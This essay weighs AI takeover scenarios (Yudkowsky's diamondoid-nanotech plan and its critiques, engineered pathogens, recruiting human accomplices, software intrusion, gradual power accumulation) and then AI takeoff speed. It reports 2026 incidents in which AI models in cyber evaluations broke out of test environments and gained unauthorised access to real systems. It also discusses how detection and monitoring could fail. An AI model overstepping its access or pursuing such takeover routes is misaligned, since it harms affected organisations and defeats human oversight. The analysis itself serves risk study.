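The best-known plan that leaves almost no room for error comes from Yudkowsky. *Contra EY*, a LessWrong post, quotes his 2022 version, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make biological molecules to order and gets an unsuspecting person to mix the products. The mixture forms a tiny factory that builds better machines, and those machines build "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound, meaning that a powerful enough AI could do at least this much.

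The idea draws on *Nanosystems* (1992), in which the engineer Eric Drexler calculated what people could build if they could move individual atoms into place (*mechanosynthesis*). *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the current version of the case. Algae are already solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and can double in number in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a designer could do much better than nature, because evolution mostly reaches designs through small changes that are each useful on their own, and because only weak forces hold most proteins in shape. In 1998 Robert Freitas designed an artificial blood cell, a tiny pressure vessel made of a material such as diamond. It would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of red blood cells, but nobody knows how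 to make one.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an early superintelligence might be unable to build everything that physics allows. Their best guess is that it could build self-copying machines, because the problem seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and they don't expect testing to take very long. The scenario depends heavily on this guess, and the examples from biology do little to support it. Algae show that self-copying machines can exist, but they evolved through billions of years of trial and error, so they are no evidence about how few trials a good designer would need.

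### What happened when scientists tried

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal describes a collaboration that began in the early 2000s, with Freitas and Ralph Merkle as its leading members, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Its planned first step was to use a pointed tool to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface.

A tool that small cannot grip the atoms it carries, so it has to bond with them. titotal compares this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then tearing your hand away. In the collaboration's calculations, lowering the atoms onto the surface released about 3 electronvolts of energy, so they would attach readily. Pulling the tool away and leaving the atoms behind took about 5 electronvolts, more than pulling it away with the atoms still attached. In simulations, the atoms stayed on the surface in one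 attempt out of five with a germanium tip and never with a silicon tip. In a later simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time. titotal doubts that result, though one reader suggested that the atoms' vibrations could explain it.

Only one team in the collaboration did experiments. Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images of its surface. Without clear images, experimenters cannot tell whether an atom has landed in the right place. The group switched to silicon, which is easier to prepare, and operated a tiny mechanical switch. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used such tools to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure.

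titotal guesses that Drexler's kind of nanotechnology is at least 60 years away at the current pace, if it is possible at all. Another post, *grey goo is unlikely*, adds that machines made largely of a rare material would struggle to multiply outdoors, much as a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae.

### Could a superintelligence skip the trials?

This history covers a few human scientists with little money. One of titotal's readers objected that what matters is whether a million superintelligences could succeed within a few years. The reader put the chance of some very powerful self-copying factory at about 50%, and the chance of one made of diamondoid at only 5%. titotal was more than 95% confident that something more impressive than bacteria is possible, but doubted that anyone could do the experiments so fast. An AI that relied on human laboratory staff would have to work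 at their pace, and to replace them it would first need people to build an automated laboratory. The reader thought that an AI with an obedient nation to direct might manage this within a year or two, though both the reader and titotal admitted that they were guessing.

*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process*, another LessWrong post, explains why some complicated machines work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board without a prototype because every chip on it behaves predictably. Nobody has a comparable set of parts for nanomachines. The first commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that the same reasoning in 2008 would have ruled out predicting how proteins fold, and that a designer could choose unusually predictable proteins, which is easier than predicting natural ones.

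That last point weakens any argument that relies on the general problem being hard. But AlphaFold learned from experimental records, and no such records exist for machines that nobody has built.

If a design has 1,000 untested steps and each has a 99% chance of working, the chance that they all work is about 0.004%. If every step has an independent backup, each step fails only once in 10,000 times, and the whole design works about 90% of the time. But the machine has to detect each failure and switch to the backup, and the two versions must not fail for the same reason. An unknown property of diamond surfaces could make both fail. A plan could also contain its own experiments, for example by making many variants and copying the ones that work. This would still be trial and error, though it would require fewer messages between the AI and a laboratory.

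Very few people have tried to estimate how much work such a technology would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes choosing a specific technology, specifying how many AIs are available and what equipment they control, and working out how long they would need. If a billion AIs as good as human experts could develop it within a few years, so could a billion smarter ones. If they probably could not, the debate could move on to what greater intelligence would add.

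titotal's readers also disagreed about how much the failure of one scenario should matter. One of them imagined a passenger who keeps warning that a ship's boilers will explode. When an expert shows that the boilers are fine, the passenger says the ship will hit a sandbar instead. The passenger may be right, but the others should now be somewhat less worried. Another reader replied that the original warning was about a saboteur, and that the boilers were only an example of what a saboteur might do. I­f a tenth of someone's estimate of the danger came from the boilers, ruling them out should remove about that much and leave the rest. Yudkowsky and Soares now say that their argument does not depend on nanotechnology, and the takeover scenario in their book does without it.

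### Engineered disease

A pathogen already copies itself and spreads, so an attacker would not have to invent self-replication or predict who infects whom. Designing a new pathogen would still be difficult, because most biological designs fail and people find the ones that work by testing. That difficulty gives less protection against someone who misuses an existing pathogen.

An attacker who released a disease would have little further control over it. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to reduce the number of rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but within a few years milder strains had become more common, because a rabbit that lived longer could infect more others. Nobody could have predicted exactly how many rabbits would survive, yet the population still fell enormously. An attacker who only wanted mass deaths would likewise not need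 precise forecasts, but killing every last person, or sparing one country, would require forecasts that nobody can make.

*Making Nanobots* points out that an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power stations and make its chips. This gives an AI with long-term goals a reason to wait, but it would not deter an AI or a terrorist group that did not care about its own survival.

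### Controlling one person, or finding one among many

Heninger and Johnson expect unpredictability to hinder "precise, long-term control" of a person. That is an obstacle to a plan that requires a particular official to do a specific thing on a chosen day next year, since an illness or a chance conversation could upset it. Regular contact with the official would help, because the AI could correct its approach every few days instead of forecasting a whole year, but it would also give the official and their colleagues more chances to notice what it was doing.

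Many plans do not need a particular person. Suppose an AI needs one accomplice, and each person it approaches has a one in 1,000 chance of agreeing. If it approaches 10,000 people, ten will agree on average, and it is almost certain to find at least one without having to predict who. For an aim such as winning a close vote, a small average effect could be enough, although in experiments the effects of persuasion faded and people were hard to reach.

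The danger for the AI is that someone raises the alarm. If each approach succeeds with probability *s* and exposes the plan with probability *e*, and the AI continues until one of these happens, then

chance of succeeding before exposure = *s* / (*s* + *e*).

With *s* at one in 1,000 and *e* at one in 100, the AI succeeds only about 9% of the time, however many people it could approach. A more capable AI could raise *s* and lower *e* by choosing better targets and better stories, without predicting anyone exactly. Defenders can raise *e* by making suspicious approaches easy to report and by acting on the reports. They can also require two people to approve a dangerous action. If each would give in 1% of the time and they decide independently, both would give in once in 10,000 times.

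### Why software is different

Engineers build computers to behave repeatably. Given the same program, data and starting state, a computer normally does the same thing each time, whereas two cells from the same dish may respond differently to the same drug. An attacker can often get an exact copy of a program, practise on it thousands of times in an hour and restore it after each failure. Once an attack works, it may also work on every other computer running the same version. Yudkowsky and Soares note that software engineers also experiment constantly, because changing a program is quick and cheap.

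Attackers still need facts such as passwords and how a company has connected its computers, but they may be able to learn these by probing the system. Consequences outside the computer are harder to predict. An attacker may know that a command will switch off a pump, but not how the operators or the government will respond.

In 2026 AI models broke into systems that nobody had prepared as targets. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. They had reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

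The Claude models were doing exercises in breaking into practice systems, and had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. TechSpot reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open, and that one model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

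Since the exercises were meant to involve only practice systems, the models presumably had to learn about the real ones during the exercises. They did not need long forecasts or physical trials. This supports the view that greater ability quickly brings greater control in software. It does not show that an AI could disable a country's infrastructure or manage what followed. The models also lacked the safeguards in public versions, and Anthropic's first three incidents involved only six of 141,006 test runs.

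The incidents also show that a break-in may be discovered late. Anthropic found its cases by searching old transcripts after OpenAI's announcement. That search missed a fourth case, which the company disclosed in September. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others.

### Gaining power gradually

A gradual takeover requires the least foresight at each step. An AI could earn money, win allies and gain control of infrastructure much as companies and political movements do, revising its plans every few months. A failed investment would cost it money but need not end the plan, though being caught would do far more damage. Chaos would make the details unpredictable, but the AI could accept many different routes to power.

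The hardest part for an AI may be doing without people. *Contra EY* observes that even a pencil depends on mines, forests, railways and factories in several countries. It quotes another forum user's estimate that an existing chip factory takes 14 to 24 weeks to turn raw materials into finished products. It concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years to build a supply chain that could run without human workers, because earlier inventions developed slowly. Aircraft, for example, took 27 years from the Wright brothers' first work to mass production.

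One reader objected that some inventions took a long time because few people worked on them. Another doubted that humanity would survive for more than a year after AI could plan as well as most accountants. Neither the one-year figure nor the 30-year estimate comes from a model of the work involved, and the 30-year estimate relies partly on what robots could not do in 2022. *Contra EY* still predicts that an AI would destroy humanity, after spending those decades persuading people to give it control of their supply chains.

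### Do these limits protect people?

Physical trials take time and leave traces, such as deliveries, unusual equipment and staff who may talk. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping a secret nanotechnology project if they looked for one. *Making Nanobots* argues that as long as an AI needs people to keep it running, researchers can study it and correct its faults, even if it is far more capable than they are.

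An attacker needs only one workable route. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one would work 65% of the time. Routes that all require a hidden laboratory are not independent, so watching laboratories could block several at once. Watching them would not block attacks on software, or an AI that gained power openly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists takeover by the people who control a superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by the AI. A government that controlled a superintelligence could run experiments in its own laboratories, so it might not need to hide some of them.

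Defenders also have to predict the AI. In one way this is easier than predicting a person, because developers can copy an AI model and test it thousands of times, but they can still miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaved at a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, developers would have a 96% chance of missing the problem in 1,000 tests. They would need about 70,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. These figures assume the model behaves in tests as it does in real use.

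Developers can also misunderstand behaviour they have already seen. In July, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic concluded in a new assessment that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic's first explanation was wrong even though the company had complete transcripts and could question the same models again.

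Defenders can use feedback too, so they do not have to predict everything an AI will do. They can restrict what it can reach, watch its actions and shut it down at the first sign of trouble. This works only if they notice the trouble before the AI does serious damage. They may have months to do so in a laboratory but only minutes on a computer network. Several safeguards are better than one if they fail independently. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that the incidents at all three companies involved the same outside firm, so a weakness in that firm's methods could have exposed all of them.

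## What do the limits imply for takeoff speed?

Forecasts of takeoff often combine three changes that could happen at very different speeds. AI could speed up AI research, which takes place mostly on computers and is limited mainly by computing power. It could invent and build new physical technology, such as medicines, robots and power stations, but that also requires slow experiments, measurements nobody has made yet and new equipment. Firms, governments and households could adopt what AI produces, but laws and habits can slow them, and they sometimes have reasons to resist. Fast progress in AI research might therefore not transform the world quickly.

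### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's AI agents complete research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. By type of work, the success rate was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

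OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures do not isolate improvements in ability. The figures also do not show how much faster the research went. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown substantially. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa roughly estimates in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what individual researchers there achieve.

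If research is going faster, the models should be improving faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports one measure of this improvement, the *log-perplexity* of the company's base models. A base model is a language model that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is equal to that of a choice among four equally likely options.

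*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, perplexity used to fall by 2% a year and now falls by 14%.

AI may not be the reason the line is steep. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to train larger base models for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together. The steep line also covers less than a year.

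Log-perplexity is a narrow measure. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, though they came out almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that log-perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI also tested its models on only a small amount of text, all from its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

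Two broader capability indexes, ECI and MCI, show no such break in the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. So there is good evidence that AI now does a large share of the work at leading companies, but weaker evidence that this has made AI improve faster.

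### Experiments that run on computers

AI researchers can copy and restore a model like any other software, which biologists cannot do with a cell. They can also change one thing in a copy, run it alongside the original, and read every number inside the model. More processors allow more experiments at once, and faster processors shorten each one. Researchers can often predict how a large model will perform by training small ones.

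Those predictions can be wrong because some improvements show their full value only in large models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. It needs less computation than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach the same performance. The saving is about 6-fold in training runs of about 10¹⁵ operations, 28-fold at 10¹⁷, and an estimated 91-fold at the scale of the original 2017 Transformer. A laboratory that could run only the smallest experiments would have greatly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at larger scales.

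The largest runs also take three to four months, according to outside estimates that gw cites. If each generation of AI had to finish such a run before it could design the next, there would be only three or four generations a year, however fast the AI thought.

Within these limits, better AI could still do better research, which would produce better AI, and so on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, works out when this loop would keep speeding up without more computing power. It multiplies three quantities: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. Using the paper's estimates for the first and third quantities, the product would exceed 1 at Anthropic if switching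 from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. That seems like a small gain, but the economists have almost no evidence on whether any company has achieved the gain it would need.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) shows why cheaper AI might not be enough. In its model, research consists of many tasks, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another. Cheaper AI adds labour only to tasks that AI can already do. The tasks that still need people limit overall progress until more capable AI can take them over. Open-ended research may be one of these tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that leading agents do it poorly, but leaves open whether AI would need this skill to keep improving itself.

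### How much thought replaces an experiment?

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like Amodei's planes and pilots. Suppose technological progress depends equally on thought, *T*, and physical experiment, *E*, and both start at 1. For any elasticity *σ* other than 0 and 1,

pace of progress = (½*T*ʳ + ½*E*ʳ)^(1/*r*), where *r* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

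At an elasticity of 0.5, *r* is −1 and the pace is 2/(1/*T* + 1/*E*). If the amount of experiment stays at 1, even unlimited thought only doubles the pace. The same arithmetic applies to Yudkowsky and Soares's shopping trip, where instant travel still leaves an hour of choosing groceries. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(*TE*), so a thousandfold increase in thought speeds up progress about 32-fold. The table shows the speedup at other elasticities.

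| Elasticity | 10 times the thought | 1,000 times the thought | Unlimited thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no ceiling |

Small differences in the assumed elasticity can therefore lead to very different forecasts. Nobody has measured the elasticity for physical experiments in general, and it surely differs between fields.

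The closest evidence comes from AI research, where the possible bottleneck is computing power rather than physical experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of how well researchers can substitute for computing power, but its two models gave opposite answers. In one, they are strong substitutes. The other accounts for the rising cost of experiments on AI models near the size of the largest ones, and its elasticity of substitution is about zero, meaning that more researchers can barely make up for a shortage of computing power.

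Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, judged that extra AI labour had already made AI research about twice as fast, without a shortage of computing power slowing it down. If labour and computing power have equal weights and the elasticity between them is 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double the speed. So if Davidson is right, either the elasticity is higher or computing power matters less than labour. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that computing power could still become a bottleneck later.

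For technology as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, uses a formula with an elasticity of 1 and gives thought a weight of 0.7. A thousandfold increase in thought raises research effort about 126-fold, before adjusting for duplicated work and for ideas becoming harder to find. The weight comes from American data in which labour makes up about 70% of spending on research and development. But that share is consistent with any elasticity, and with the same weight and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited thought would raise research effort only 3.3-fold. Some of the labour is manual laboratory work rather than thought, though Forethought replies that AI could take over some costs that are not currently labour.

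The elasticity probably rises if people or AIs have time to change their methods, for example by replacing tests on mice with quicker ones.

### Why do forecasts of new technology differ so much?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who analysed OpenAI's data, has made one of the boldest forecasts. Epoch AI quotes her prediction that a large population of superhuman AIs would probably develop "near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two. Amodei expects 50 to 100 years of progress in biology to happen in 5 to 10 years.

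In the production example, if the amount of experiment stays the same and the weights are equal, the tenfold speedup Amodei forecasts requires 100 times as much thought at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, no amount of thought is enough. Cotra doesn't say how long her technologies would otherwise take. If the answer is two centuries, developing them in two years is a hundredfold speedup, which requires 10,000 times as much thought at an elasticity of 1 and is impossible at 0.8.

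But the amount of experimentation could grow. AIs could direct the building of robots, which could then build laboratories, factories and more robots. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the result an industrial explosion, a rapid and lasting increase in the rate at which industry expands. According to Epoch AI, Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size in weeks. If it doubled every month, a one-megawatt plant could match the world's present average electricity supply, about 3.5 million megawatts, in under two years.

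Binder's calculation assumes that capable robots are already plentiful, and it concerns copying solar panels, which requires no new discovery. Developing new technology requires experiments, and a thousand new laboratories can run a thousand experiments at once but cannot finish a year-long experiment in a week. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that fixed delays of a few years may occur, but argues that they would only postpone a period in which a century of progress takes a decade. That seems right if each delay occurs once, but the delays add up if each new technology depends on slow tests of the one before.

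### One technology at a time

Epoch AI proposes estimating how long AIs would need to develop one particular technology, which would make such disagreements easier to settle. The estimate might assume, for instance, that AIs can do any remote worker's job and that each needs one high-end chip. The analyst could then change the assumptions one at a time to see which matters most. Most existing forecasts predict economic growth instead, which reveals little about when a particular weapon or medicine would arrive. Epoch AI knows of only one public example of such an estimate, Binder's work on solar power.

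Epoch AI defends the idea with two successes. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around the world, about 19 years before it became possible. Epoch AI admits it picked these cases to make its point. Drexler's *Nanosystems* is a less encouraging case, because nobody has built his machines in the 34 years since he published his calculations.

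Even the successes were more accurate about what was possible than about how people would do it. Clarke imagined crewed space stations, partly because 1940s electronics needed regular repairs. An estimate of development time has to get more of the details right than a proof of possibility does, but it can still be useful as a lower limit. For example, the treatment periods in rentosertib's phase 2 and phase 3 trials add up to 64 weeks, so no amount of intelligence could have completed the two trials in sequence in less time.

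### Does AI need practice in the real world?

Cotra's forecast assumes that automated AI research would produce AIs that are superhuman at almost everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects AIs that improve themselves inside a data centre to score higher and higher on tests without becoming much better at most real jobs.

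Reed starts from the claim that AI becomes good at what it can practise. Programmers have left billions of lines of code, which are examples of the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet contains only descriptions and advice, and learning from those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. A more efficient learner would not help if the relevant data did not exist. Reed doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

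Reed argues that simulations would not fill the gap, because much of the missing information is how customers, opponents or voters will react, which nobody knows until they react. This applies Hayek's argument about competition to training AI. Reed compares the isolated AI to himself playing Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that takes about 12 hours. He spends weeks planning a strategy that is useless within minutes.

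There is evidence that tests can mislead even in programming, where data are plentiful. METR found in March 2026 that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

The strongest objection is that an AI could learn on the job. People become competent in unfamiliar professions within months or years, and an AI that learned faster might need only days. Reed answers that developers could not tell which learning method works best without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This seems too pessimistic, because developers could test learning itself on thousands of invented games and tasks that are new to the AI. They could not be sure, however, that the results would carry over to running a company. The AI models that broke into real computer systems in 2026 had been told that they were in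 a simulation, so skills from practice can carry over. But that was in software, where Reed expects AI to do best.

Even if Reed is right that AI has to practise in the real world, it could do so quickly. A million copies of a model working in different firms for a year, and sharing what they learned, would gain a million years of experience. They would still have to wait for slow results, such as whether a new product sells or a bridge lasts. Reed's argument therefore gives a good reason to expect a delay between automated AI research and broad superintelligence, but not an estimate of how long it would be.

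### How quickly would people adopt it?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on changes in AI's abilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

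The history of electricity supports those who expect a slow takeoff. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors provided only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They did not reach half until around 1920. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which required new buildings and new ways of organising work.

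Adoption can be much faster when a tool fits into people's existing work and they choose it themselves. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents, valued at list prices, rose by 62% between September and October 2026, to $2,400. OpenAI says part of the rise may come from a shift to more expensive models. When surveyed about a hypothetical choice, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff rather than lose the agents. But few customers are as willing to adopt AI as an AI company, and hospitals and courts cannot change their procedures as freely.

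Kapoor and his colleagues differ from Cotra partly over how much AI would depend on existing organisations. New firms run mostly by AI would not have to retrain anyone, and competition could force older firms to copy them or close. The new firms would still need customers, land and permission to build. A government that wanted a military advantage could remove some of these obstacles, and an AI that had seized power could ignore many of them, but neither could make a slow experiment finish sooner.

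AI research could therefore advance quickly while hospitals, factories and power grids change much more slowly. During that time, AI would far surpass people at software but still have to wait for laboratory work and construction.
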